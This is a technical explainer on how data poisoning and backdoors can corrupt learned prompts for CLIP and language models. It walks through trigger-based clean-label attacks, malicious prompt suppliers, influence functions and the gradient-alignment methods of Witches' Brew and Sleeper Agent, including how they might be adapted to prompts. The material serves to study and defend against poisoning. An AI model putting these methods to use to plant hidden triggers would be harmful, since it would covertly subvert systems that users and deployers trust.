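# Security of prompt learning: how small changes to training data can steer learned prompts

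## What prompt learning trains and where an attacker can interfere

Prompt learning adapts a large pretrained neural network, the backbone, to a particular task by training a small extra input, the prompt, while leaving the network's own weights unchanged. The backbone then receives the prompt together with every ordinary input. Researchers developed the method for language models and for models that match images with text, largely because one copy of the backbone can serve any number of tasks, each with its own small prompt. The prompt contains what the system learned about the task, so an attacker who can influence the examples, labels or training used to produce it can influence what the whole system does.

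### A soft prompt in front of a sentence

A language model first replaces each word or word fragment (a token) with a vector, a list of numbers, from a table that it learned in pretraining. A prompt written in English can only use vectors from that table, whereas a soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, placed before the sentence, whose values training can set to anything. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines a soft prompt as an L × d matrix, where L is the number of made-up tokens and d is the length of each of the model's vectors.

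*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes the simplest version of prompt learning, using Google's T5 language models. Given a passage with a yes-or-no question, the model turns the text into n vectors, adds p prompt vectors in front, and runs all p + n through the fixed network. A loss function then measures how much probability the network gave to the correct answer. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for tracing an error back to the numbers that caused it, runs through every layer of the network, but the update changes only the p prompt vectors. Training repeats this for up to 30,000 steps and produces only those vectors.

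For the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, prompts for this model matched ordinary fine-tuning, in which every weight can change. On smaller models, prompts did worse than fine-tuning. The main comparison used prompts of 100 vectors, but the largest model gave strong results even with one, so 4,096 numbers can be enough to steer it.

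### Learned context in front of a class name

The second case is CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs so that a picture and its caption produce feature vectors pointing in similar directions. To classify a picture, a user writes one description per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), and CLIP picks the description whose vector is closest to the picture's. Accuracy depends a good deal on the wording. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, found that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy on one dataset by more than 5%.

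Their method, CoOp, replaces the words around the class name with learned context vectors. The prompt for each class is M trainable vectors followed by the ordinary word vectors of the class name, and usually all classes share the same M vectors. CLIP's classification rule stays as it was. Write f for the image feature, w_i for the text feature of the prompt that names class i, and K for the number of classes. The probability of class i is then

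$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau)}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The fraction is a softmax, which turns K similarity scores into K probabilities that add up to 1. CLIP learned the temperature τ in pretraining, and a small τ magnifies small differences in similarity. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, caps the multiplier 1/τ at 100. At that cap, with two classes at similarities of 0.30 and 0.27, the gap of 0.03 becomes 3, the odds become e³, or about 20 to 1, and CLIP gives the first class a probability of 95%. A prompt that shifts the text features by a few hundredths can therefore reverse a confident answer.

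Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp on 1 to 16 labelled images per class (few-shot training). With 16 images per class, the average gain over handwritten prompts on 11 datasets was around 15 percentage points. In CoOp, the image feature f does not depend on the prompt, so training can only change the directions of the class vectors w_i. With a shared context, it changes all of them at once. An attacker can therefore use a mark on a picture to change the answer only if the mark already changes the feature that the fixed image encoder produces.

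Other forms of prompt learning are less restricted. *A Survey of Low-shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation via Representer Theorem* (2024) describes CoCoOp, which adds a small network that adjusts the context vectors for each image, and MaPLe, which trains prompts in the text encoder and transforms them into further prompts for the image encoder. Visual prompts are trainable pixels or tokens in the input of an image model. Prefix tuning, used for language models, inserts trained vectors at every layer instead of only the first. Some systems search for a better instruction in plain words instead of training vectors.

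### How small a prompt is

CoOp's default prompt has 16 shared vectors of width 512, or 16 × 512 = 8,192 trainable numbers. The count is the same for CLIP models with a ResNet-50, ViT-B/32 or ViT-B/16 image encoder, since all three have a text encoder of width 512, according to the original CLIP paper. The larger ViT-L/14 model has a text width of 768, so its prompt would have 12,288 trainable numbers.

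CLIP's parameter count also depends on the version. *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP* (2026) lists 149.62 million parameters for the ViT-B/16 model, and *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) gives the same total, with 86.19 million in the image encoder and 63.43 million in the text encoder. The prompt is about 0.0055% of that, or one trainable number for every 18,000 or so fixed ones. The prompt's context vectors are the only part trained. *Concept-Constrained Prompt Learning for Few-Shot CLIP Adaptation* (Sang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on CoOp, also trains only the shared context vectors and keeps both encoders fixed. The 0.0055% figure applies to ViT-B/16, but most of the CoOp experiments used ResNet-50.

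Prompt methods as a family are much less uniform than this one figure suggests. *Towards Efficient Vision-Language Tuning* (2023) counts the trainable parameters of several ways to adapt CLIP, two of which are not prompt methods:

| Method | What it trains | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp, short prompt | Shared context vectors | 2,100 |
| CoCoOp | Context vectors and a small network that adjusts them per image | 35,400 |
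| LoRA | Small corrections to the backbone's weight matrices | 129,000 |
| Adapter | Small extra layers | 525,500 |
| MaPLe | Prompts for both encoders and the transformations between them | 3,548,000 |

Prompt learning can involve many trainable parameters. MaPLe trains about 27 times as many parameters as LoRA, which is not a prompt method. CoOp has a variant that learns a separate context for each class, and with 16 vectors per class, it would train more than 8 million parameters on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. An experiment that compares a learned prompt with full fine-tuning changes both where the training happens and how many parameters are trained.

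### Poisoning, backdoors and how to score them

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as the deliberate insertion of malicious samples into a training set to manipulate the trained model. In a hypothetical example, a mapping agency trains a CLIP prompt to sort satellite photographs into ten kinds of land, using 16 labelled photographs of each, 160 in all. An attacker wants the model to classify every photograph with a small coloured square in one corner as "forest".

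The hidden behaviour is a backdoor and the square is its trigger. Photographs without the square should come out as they always did, or the agency would notice. The attacker has two broad ways to plant the behaviour:

- In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker takes eight photographs of factories, adds the square to each and changes their labels to "forest". Anyone who looks at the pictures next to the labels can spot the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues put most backdoor attacks in this group.
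- In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the square to eight photographs of real forest and leaves the labels alone. Every label is correct, so a check of the labels finds nothing. The attack is harder to pull off, because the trees already explain the label and training has less reason to rely on the square.

An attacker could also swap labels without adding a square. This is still poisoning, but it creates no backdoor because there is no trigger. Instead, it makes the model more likely to misclassify ordinary photographs. Annotators can produce the same kind of data by accident.

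Two numbers describe the result. Suppose the agency has 1,000 test photographs, 100 of each kind. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary photographs that the system classifies correctly, so 850 correct answers give 85%. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the tester adds the square to the 900 photographs that do not show forest and counts how many are classified as "forest". If 720 are, the ASR is 80%. Neither number means much alone, since a prompt that produces "forest" for every photograph has an ASR of 100% but is useless to the attacker, who needs the agency to keep using it. Testing an unpoisoned prompt on the same 900 photographs with the square gives a baseline. If 18 are classified as "forest", the baseline is 2%, and poisoning accounts for the other 78 points.

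Papers define attack scores in slightly different ways, which can mislead readers. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) reports "backdoor accuracy", the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, and does not exclude images that already belonged to the target class. Suppose the agency's unpoisoned prompt also recognises 90 of the 100 stamped forest photographs. Its backdoor accuracy would then be 108 out of 1,000, or 10.8%, without any attack, compared with an ASR of 2%.

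### Four attackers

Everything so far has assumed a data-only attacker, who can alter training photographs while the agency runs the training itself. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, call this the most common assumption in the literature on language-model fine-tuning. Such an attacker might contribute to a public dataset or upload files to a commercial tuning service. The victim still chooses the starting values, learning rate and stopping point, so the poisoned examples can affect the prompt only through a training process that someone else designed. Few-shot training gives each example more influence, since one photograph is 0.6% of the agency's data.

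The prompt supplier has a much easier job than an attacker who can only influence the prompt through its training data. In *BadCLIP* (2023), a customer buys prompt learning from a malicious third party. The backbone stays fixed and clean, but the supplier knows its architecture and weights, has 16 images per class and controls the whole training run. The supplier can therefore choose the loss function and adjust the prompt's numbers directly. The supplier also aims for high accuracy on clean images, which encourages customers to adopt the prompt. *BadCLIP* also considers a supplier who has to train on a different dataset from the customer's.

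In federated prompt learning, many clients tune a prompt on private data and a server combines their results over repeated rounds. A malicious client controls its own data, its own training and the prompt update it sends. It does not control the honest clients or how the server merges the updates, so its influence is diluted. Khan and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker than a single malicious client. By default, their attacker controls 25% of the clients, and each malicious client optimises its trigger together with its local prompt.

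The last attacker attacks the backbone before any prompt exists, for instance by poisoning the pretraining data or by tampering with an image encoder and publishing it. The finished system may then contain a backdoor even if the agency's 160 photographs are clean and nobody has tampered with its training. Khan and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate setting from their own, and Li and colleagues place them in a separate phase before tuning starts.

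Results for one of these attackers do not carry over to another. A supplier who reaches an ASR near 100% has shown that a prompt can hold a backdoor, but not that altering eight training photographs could put one there. Likewise, when an attack through the data alone fails, a supplier could still deliver a backdoored prompt. Defences are limited in the same way, since filtering the training photographs does not protect against a prompt that was trained elsewhere. Li and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch on fine-tuned language models. They paired attacks from one phase of tuning with defences from another and found that a defence built for one phase rarely worked against attacks from the others.

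### Are few parameters the weakness?

People often suspect that task knowledge stored in few parameters is easier to corrupt, but the opposite is also plausible. Khan and colleagues describe the prompt as a "narrower attack surface" than a full model, since the attacker has fewer numbers to write into. The question is hard to settle partly because "easier to corrupt" can mean at least three things.

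The same poisoned examples may change a learned prompt's behaviour more than they would change a fine-tuned model's. Zhou and colleagues say that CoOp "is sensitive to noisy labels", based on weak results on Food101, a dataset of food photographs with some wrong labels. But they blame the same noise for poor results from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's fixed image features, so the Food101 results don't show that prompts are especially sensitive. Lester and colleagues argue the opposite, because a prompt cannot change the backbone and so has less room to memorise words that merely happen to accompany an answer. After training on Wikipedia questions, their prompts scored 66.8 on textbook questions (on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer) against 54.3 for full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning did slightly better on two of the six unfamiliar datasets. A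 backdoor trigger is also a cue that happens to accompany an answer, so the argument ought to apply to backdoors too. However, nobody had planted a cue in those datasets, and an attacker picks one that training will find. Settling the question requires an experiment that keeps the poison and the backbone the same and varies only the number or the place of the trainable parameters.

A prompt's small size can also make a corrupted prompt easier to pass on. At four bytes per number, a prompt of 8,192 numbers takes up 32 kilobytes, while the ViT-B/16 model takes up about 600 megabytes. A customer can load the prompt next to a backbone they already trust, and a check of the backbone will find nothing wrong. This risk could remain even if prompts were very hard to poison through training data. Small size also helps the victim, since deleting the prompt removes everything its training added.

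A soft prompt is harder to inspect than a handwritten instruction. Zhou and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to each learned vector. For a dataset of pets they found "fluffy" and "paw", but the words made little sense together, and they warn that the nearest word may not reflect what a vector does. Lester and colleagues found clusters of related words around individual vectors but could not read the prompt as a whole either. It is less clear whether a soft prompt is harder to inspect than 150 million retrained weights, because nobody can read those either, and a reviewer who has a known-good prompt for the same task has only 8,192 numbers to compare.

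## How one training example moves a learned prompt

A training example affects a learned prompt only through its gradient, which lists how fast the loss on that example would rise as each number in the prompt increases. An attacker who can alter only the training data, such as a photograph or its label, must therefore influence the prompt by changing these gradients.

### One gradient step

In the mapping agency example, p denotes all the trainable numbers in the CoOp prompt. For one photograph, CLIP gives each of the ten kinds of land a probability P_i. The loss is −log P_y, where y is the class on the label, so it is small when the model gives that class a high probability. Backpropagation through the fixed text encoder computes the gradient of the loss with respect to p. Training then moves p a short distance against this gradient, which lowers the loss on the photograph.

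With a learning rate α, the step is

$$p_{\text{new}}=p-\alpha\,g,\qquad g=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(P_i-[i=y]\big)\,\nabla_p\cos(w_i,f)$$

where [i = y] is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for the others, and the remaining symbols are those of CLIP's classification rule. In practice, training averages g over a batch of photographs.

The term in round brackets is the model's error on class i, and it is why a wrong label can move the prompt so far. In the earlier example with two classes, CLIP gave the first a probability of 95%. If the photograph is labelled as that class, the error is 0.05 and the prompt hardly moves. Changing the label to the other class raises the error to 0.95, which makes the gradient about 20 times as long and reverses its direction. Whether a few such labels do lasting damage depends on the rest of the training data and has to be tested by experiment.

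### What one example is worth after training

A single training step shows which way an example moves the prompt, but the other examples also affect where it ends up. Suppose training has run until the average loss cannot fall any further, so the gradients of the n examples sum to zero. If an attacker then alters one example and changes its gradient by Δg, the average gradient becomes Δg/n, and further training moves the prompt until the average is zero again.

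How far it has to move depends on the curvature H of the average loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the prompt moves. If the prompt moves by Δp, the average gradient changes by about HΔp, and this has to cancel Δg/n. So

$$\Delta p\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\Delta g$$

For a prompt with 8,192 numbers, H is a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. The formula is a form of influence function, a tool from robust statistics. Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) to estimate, without retraining, what would happen if a training example were changed or missing.

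In a simplified case, the prompt is a single number, the curvature is 0.1, and the attacker increases one example's gradient by 0.5. With 16 training examples, the prompt moves by −0.5 / (16 × 0.1), or about −0.31. With 1,600 examples, it moves by about −0.003. The loss on another photograph changes by about the move times the gradient of the loss on that photograph. If that gradient is −2, the loss rises by about 0.62 with 16 training examples and by about 0.006 with 1,600.

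The 1/n in the formula depends on the number of training examples, which is small in few-shot training, and not on the size of the prompt. The two are easy to confuse because people tend to use prompt learning when they have few examples. If the agency trained on 16 photographs, each would get a weight of 1/16 even if it fine-tuned all 150 million of CLIP's parameters, and if it trained a tiny prompt on 1,600 photographs, each would get 1/1,600. The number of trainable parameters affects H and Δg, but the formula alone does not show whether training more of them makes the change in behaviour larger or smaller.

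With few-shot training, an attacker also needs to alter fewer examples, though not a smaller share of the data. Altering 8 of 160 photographs changes 5% of the data, as does altering 80 of 1,600. If the curvature and the average gradient change are the same in both cases, the formula predicts the same shift.

Curvature matters as much as n. If the curvature in the one-number example were 10 instead of 0.1, 16 examples would hold the prompt as firmly as 1,600 did. An attacker therefore wants to move the prompt in flat directions, where moving it barely raises the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang saw this in an attack on a classifier of dogs and fish. They trained only the last layer of Inception v3, a pretrained image network, on 900 pictures of each animal. The trained model classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. For each of the 591, they tried to make the model give the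 wrong answer by altering training pictures, retraining the last layer after every round of changes.

The attack succeeded on 57% of the targets when it altered one of the 1,800 training pictures, on 77% when it altered two, and on all but one target when it altered ten. The pixel changes were tiny, but they shifted the features that Inception computed by about the typical distance between a training picture and the centre of its class. The attack altered the pictures along directions in which the training data varied little, which made the model overfit in those directions.

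This experiment is the closest to prompt learning of the image-classifier experiments in this section, because the attacker knew the fixed network and training changed only a small part on top of it. It also shows that 1,800 training examples do not guarantee safety. But Koh and Liang poisoned the data separately for each target, and their changes were so small that saving a poisoned picture as an ordinary 8-bit image would erase them. The result is therefore better evidence of sensitivity to small changes in training data than of a practical attack.

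### Where the formula breaks down

Koh and Liang derive the formula assuming that the loss is strictly convex (shaped like a single bowl) and that the model is exactly at its minimum. Soft prompt training meets neither condition. The many layers between the prompt and the loss make the loss non-convex, so training can settle in different places depending on where it starts. An altered example might send training toward a different minimum, and the curvature around the original one cannot predict that.

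People also stop training early, before the gradients cancel. In the one-number example with 16 photographs, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and training starts from the old optimum. After 100 steps, the prompt has moved by about 0.20 instead of 0.31. Early stopping reduces movement most in flat directions, where training is slowest. It doesn't remove the 1/n factor, because each step still averages over all the examples.

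Koh and Liang tested how much these violations matter on a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 steps. They had to add a damping term, a small constant that makes the estimated curvature positive in every direction. Among the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual effects of removing an image had a correlation of 0.86. That is good enough to pick out the images that matter most, but the predicted size of each effect may still be wrong.

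A few-shot prompt probably needs damping too. Once the prompt fits its training photographs well, almost all the curvature comes from the softmax. With 160 photographs and ten classes, the softmax can produce curvature in at most 160 × 9 = 1,440 of the prompt's 8,192 directions. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 6,752, the loss is nearly flat, so the undamped formula divides by values close to zero.

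The formula is also less accurate for large changes, because it extrapolates in a straight line. Its leading error grows with the square of the shift, so a shift 100 times as large brings an error about 10,000 times as large. Few-shot training produces these large shifts, so the formula is least reliable where it predicts the most danger. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, make a similar point about removing a whole group of examples at once. Their second-order correction brought the estimates closer to the truth for linear models.

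Researchers have still applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). But the resulting scores are not necessarily correct. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three approximations on GPT-2-type language models by retraining the models on controlled splits of the data. Examples with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property under study, and the results varied across settings. For prompts, the formula helps show what makes an example powerful, but supporting a claim about the size of an effect requires retraining.

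### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The sensitivity formula starts from a given change to the data and estimates its effect. An attacker has the reverse problem of finding a change that produces a particular effect. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. They write it for all the weights of a network, but it looks the same for a prompt:

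$$\min_{\delta\in C}\;L_{\text{adv}}\big(p^*(\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{p}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,p)$$

In the inner problem, on the right, the victim trains a prompt p* on the photographs x_i with their labels y_i, without knowing that some photographs contain a change δ_i. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses these changes so that the attack loss, L_adv, is low for the resulting prompt. The set C contains the changes the attacker may make. It usually allows changes to only a few photographs and limits how much each pixel may change, so that the photographs still match their labels. A limit of 16, for instance, lets each colour value change by up to 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

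The attack loss depends on what the attacker wants. To make the model classify one photograph of a factory as forest, the attacker uses the loss on that photograph with the label "forest". For a backdoor, the attacker averages the loss over many photographs that carry the trigger, all labeled "forest". The victim never sees this loss or trains on it directly.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, uses two-level optimisation problems as a common framework for these attacks. Two-level optimisation and influence-based methods are closely related, though Zhao and colleagues list them as separate families. Koh and Liang note that their influence attack is mathematically equivalent to earlier gradient-based attacks on simpler models.

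Solving the problem exactly is hard because every trial change to the data leads to a different trained model. To learn which way to adjust a pixel, the attacker would have to differentiate through the victim's entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. MetaPoison, an attack from 2020, approximated this by differentiating through a couple of training steps at a time, on 24 networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the attack needs almost 9,000 passes through the training set. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, they estimated that it would take over 500 days on a graphics processor.

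### Making the gradients point the same way

Gradient alignment avoids differentiating through training. An attacker with no limits would put the target photograph into the training set with the wrong label, and the victim would then lower the attack loss by training on it. A clean-label attacker can't mislabel the target, so they alter the pixels of correctly labelled photographs until the gradient of those photographs points in the same direction as the mislabelled target's.

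Write g_adv for the gradient of the attack loss and g_poison for the sum of the gradients of the altered photographs with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

$$B=1-\frac{g_{\text{adv}}\cdot g_{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{poison}}\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A small training step of −αg changes the attack loss by about −α(g_adv · g), so the victim's training lowers the attacker's loss when the dot product is positive.

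A handful of poisoned images can outweigh the rest because clean images tend to have small gradients along the attacker's direction. Suppose 99 clean images each have a gradient of −0.01 along that direction, slightly against the attack. Together they contribute −0.99. One poisoned image with a gradient of +2 brings the total to +1.01, so the attack loss falls.

Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for gradient descent. If the steps are small enough and the full training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient, the attack loss falls at every step, and training approaches a point where the attack loss has zero gradient. The proof does not guarantee that the attack works, because the attack loss at that point could still be too high for the answer to change. The proof also assumes that the alignment lasts through training, but the attacker optimises the pixels for only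 one set of network weights. When they measured the alignment on one network, it stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data but was positive only at the start on clean data.

### Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent

*Witches' Brew* targets a single, unmodified test image. The attacker trains or downloads a clean network, picks training images that already have the label the attacker wants the target to get, and adjusts their pixels over 250 steps to improve the alignment. The attacker repeats this from eight random starting points and keeps the best result. The victim then trains a new network from random starting weights that the attacker does not know.

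Geiping and colleagues mostly tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. They altered 1% of the training images, with a pixel limit of 16. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, then gave the target image the attacker's label in 90% of trials, while MetaPoison achieved this in 42.5%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images altered and a pixel limit of 8. Making the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor.

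The attack was sensitive to details of the victim's training. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped the images, a common practice, its success rate fell from 100% to 32.5%. The rate recovered to about 91% when the attacker simulated the same cropping and flipping while making the poison. Targeting many images at once was much harder. With 16 targets and 4% of the data altered, each target had an 18% chance of getting the attacker's label.

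A backdoor needs to work on many images, including ones the attacker has never seen. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted gradient alignment for backdoors by averaging the attack loss over images of one class with a small coloured patch added. It altered training images from the class that the attacker wanted the model to output. These images had correct labels and did not contain the patch, so searching the training data for the trigger would find nothing.

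Changing the attack loss alone was not enough. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, basic alignment gave an ASR of 34%. Souri and colleagues raised this to 63% by poisoning the training images with the largest gradients. They also retrained the attacker's own network on the poisoned images several times while making the poison, so that the alignment would hold for a network that had already learned from them. Retraining alone raised the ASR to 59%, and both techniques together raised it to 85%. These ASRs count triggered images from only one source class, a narrower measure than counting those from every other class.

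Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92%. When 50 of the 50,000 training images were altered, the attack success rate fell to 25%. On ImageNet, it was 44% with 0.05% of the images altered. Souri and colleagues warn that these rates are averages and that results varied widely between pairs of classes. For some pairs, almost every patched image got the attacker's label, while for others few did.

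The ASR also depended on what the attacker knew about the victim's network. When Souri and colleagues made the poison with a ResNet-18 and the victim trained a different kind of network, the ASR was around 30%. Making the poison on several kinds of network at once raised it considerably. Both *Witches' Brew* and *Sleeper Agent* attacked ordinary image networks in which training could change every weight, not learned prompts.

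### What changes in prompt space

What follows is reasoning about how gradient alignment should carry over to prompts, not a measured result.

An attacker would need to guess less about a learned prompt than about a network trained from scratch. In *Witches' Brew* and *Sleeper Agent*, the victim networks started from random weights, so the attacker had to craft the poison on a substitute network and hope that it would transfer. Prompt learning usually uses a publicly released backbone and leaves it unchanged, so the attacker can download the same weights and compute the exact gradient for any photograph and any prompt. The victim's prompt and most of the training photographs may still be secret, but the attacker can train a similar prompt on similar photographs. Gradient alignment requires only the poisoned images and a trained set of parameters, not the victim's full dataset.

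Researchers in related areas already assume this kind of access. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisons the preference data used to tune models that handle images and text, while keeping every preference label correct. It assumes the attacker has full access to the initial model. Cinà and colleagues point out that assuming full knowledge of a system is often unrealistic but useful for studying the worst case. When a prompt is trained on a public backbone, it is realistic to assume that the attacker knows at least the backbone.

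A prompt gradient is also small enough to use without approximation. *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) represents each example's gradient with 768 to 8,192 numbers, for soft prompts on language models with up to 62 billion parameters. It finds bad labels by comparing the gradients of training examples with those of misclassified examples. The examples it flagged were mislabeled about twice as often as randomly chosen ones. Although the method is for cleaning data, not attacking a model, it shows that prompt gradients contain usable information about which examples cause which errors.

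A learned prompt's gradient also has far fewer components to match than a full network's. The default CoOp prompt has 8,192, while a ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million, one for each weight. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.011 in 8,192 dimensions and 0.0003 in 11 million. Real gradients are not random, but the comparison suggests that some alignment is easier to get by chance in a small space.

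But the attacker also has fewer ways to shape the gradient. In CoOp, a photograph affects the prompt only through its label and its image feature f, which has 512 numbers in the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Changes to the pixels can therefore affect the prompt's gradient only by changing those 512 numbers. When training updates every layer of a network, an altered image can affect the gradient through the activations in each layer.

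The attacker's goal may also conflict with the clean data. Suppose the square in the corner of a factory photograph barely changes its image feature. The gradient for classifying that photograph as forest is then almost the same as the gradient for classifying an ordinary factory as forest. The more closely the attacker matches this gradient, the more the poison counteracts the clean factory photographs in the training set. If the poison outweighs them, the agency sees its accuracy on clean photographs fall. Having fewer directions helps the attacker only if one of them separates photographs with the trigger from photographs without it.

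The closest related experiment is in *Witches' Brew*, where Geiping and colleagues tested their attack on progressively thinner versions of a ResNet-18. Matching only the direction of the gradient worked better except in networks less than a quarter of the usual width, where it was better to match both direction and length. The attack also seemed to benefit from the extra capacity of wider networks. An attack on prompts might therefore need a different matching rule. But a thin network still trains all its layers, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether a small prompt is easier to poison.

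## What random label errors do to learned prompts

In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that learned prompts withstand accidental label errors better than several other ways of adapting CLIP. This is surprising because a wrong label can influence a prompt about 20 times as strongly as a correct one, so a few errors might be expected to ruin a prompt trained on 16 images per class.

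The researchers used eight image datasets, covering pet breeds, flowers, food, aircraft, textures, human actions and general objects. From each they took 16 training images per class and replaced 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the labels with random labels from other classes. They then trained CoOp's 16 shared context vectors for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). For comparison, they trained other parts of the system in the same setting. The table shows each method's accuracy for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, averaged over the seven datasets other than ImageNet.

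| What is trained | Correct labels | 12.5% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on image features, random start | 65.1 | 55.8 | 31.5 |
| The same classifier, started from CLIP's class vectors | 72.1 | 62.8 | 37.5 |
| The whole text encoder | 73.4 | 62.8 | 37.2 |
| Context vectors and class-name vectors | 72.7 | 63.3 | 40.9 |
| Class-name vectors only | 72.3 | 64.5 | 43.3 |
| Shared context vectors only (CoOp) | 72.9 | 68.5 | 57.9 |

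The last five methods are within 1.3 points of each other when the labels are correct, but CoOp is almost 15 points ahead of the next best when half the labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and its accuracy fell sharply too. But that network was pretrained differently from CLIP, so the text-encoder row is better evidence about fine-tuning. The prompt doesn't always have the advantage. In another of their experiments, a linear classifier scored 22.0% on aircraft with half the labels wrong, against 19.1% for the prompt.

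Learned prompts are robust only in comparison with other kinds of training. CLIP with a handwritten prompt needs no labels, and it classified 85.8% of the pets correctly. The learned prompt scored 84.6% with 12.5% of the labels wrong and 73.1% with half of them wrong. At 50% noise, learned prompts did worse than handwritten ones on five of the eight datasets, so a handwritten prompt would often be the better choice with labels that bad.

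### Why a shared context resists wrong labels

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to the fixed class names. In pretraining, the text encoder learned how "beagle" relates to "pug", and a shared context cannot easily rearrange those relations. If someone labels a photograph of a pug as a beagle and the class names are trainable, training can fit the error by moving the vector for "beagle" towards that photograph. Fitting it by changing a shared context would move the vectors for all 37 breeds at once, which would raise the loss on many correctly labelled photographs.

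The number of trainable parameters explains the gap less well. For 37 breeds, training one vector per class name means training 18,944 parameters, about twice the 8,192 in the shared context and far fewer than the text encoder's 63 million. But with half the labels wrong, training the class names gave 53.2% accuracy on the pets, closer to the 41.2% from training the text encoder than to the 73.1% from training the shared context.

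CLIP's pretraining also lets it classify many images correctly before any prompt training. With random context vectors in front of the class names, CLIP averaged 41% on the pets over 100 draws, where guessing would give less than 3%. Wu and colleagues also trained prompts on labels that CLIP had guessed itself. On Caltech101, a dataset of general objects, 17% of these guesses were wrong, but the prompts scored 87.1%, slightly above the handwritten prompt's 86.3%. Random errors in only 12.5% of the labels had reduced accuracy to 82.5%. The comparison is not exact, because the 87.1% result combines the predictions of four prompts, but it suggests that errors CLIP already makes do less harm than random ones.

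Wu and colleagues tested whether prompts suppress mislabelled examples by comparing the gradients from 64 mislabelled and 64 correctly labelled images during training. The ratio of the mislabelled images' gradients to the correctly labelled images' gradients was lower for prompts than for a linear classifier on all four datasets they examined. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*. They measured the gradient of each image's loss with respect to CLIP's class scores and found that it was close to its largest possible value for mislabelled images.

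Both findings can be true. Li, Qi and colleagues looked at the gradient from single images, before it reaches the prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues appear to have measured the combined gradient of 64 images at the prompt itself. Mislabelled images that each produce a large gradient in a different direction can have a small combined effect on a shared context. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, much of the protection depends on the errors being random.

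### Losses that limit the pull of a wrong label

The ordinary loss, −log P_y, is called cross-entropy, and it gives the most influence to the labels that CLIP finds least believable. Wu and colleagues replaced it with generalized cross-entropy (GCE):

$$L_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-P_y^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \nabla L_{\text{GCE}}=P_y^{\,q}\,\nabla L_{\text{CE}}$$

Differentiating the first equation gives the second. GCE multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by P_y to the power q, which is small when the model assigns the label a low probability. As q approaches 0, GCE becomes cross-entropy. At q = 1, it becomes mean absolute error (MAE), up to a constant factor. Wu and colleagues used q = 0.7.

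Pan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NLPrompt*, used MAE itself, which adds up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the label. This comes to 2(1 − P_y), and its gradient is 2P_y times that of cross-entropy. In the earlier two-class example, the size of the error term in the gradient depends on the loss as follows:

| Loss | Label CLIP believes (P_y = 0.95) | Label CLIP disbelieves (P_y = 0.05) |
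|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| MAE | 0.095 | 0.095 |

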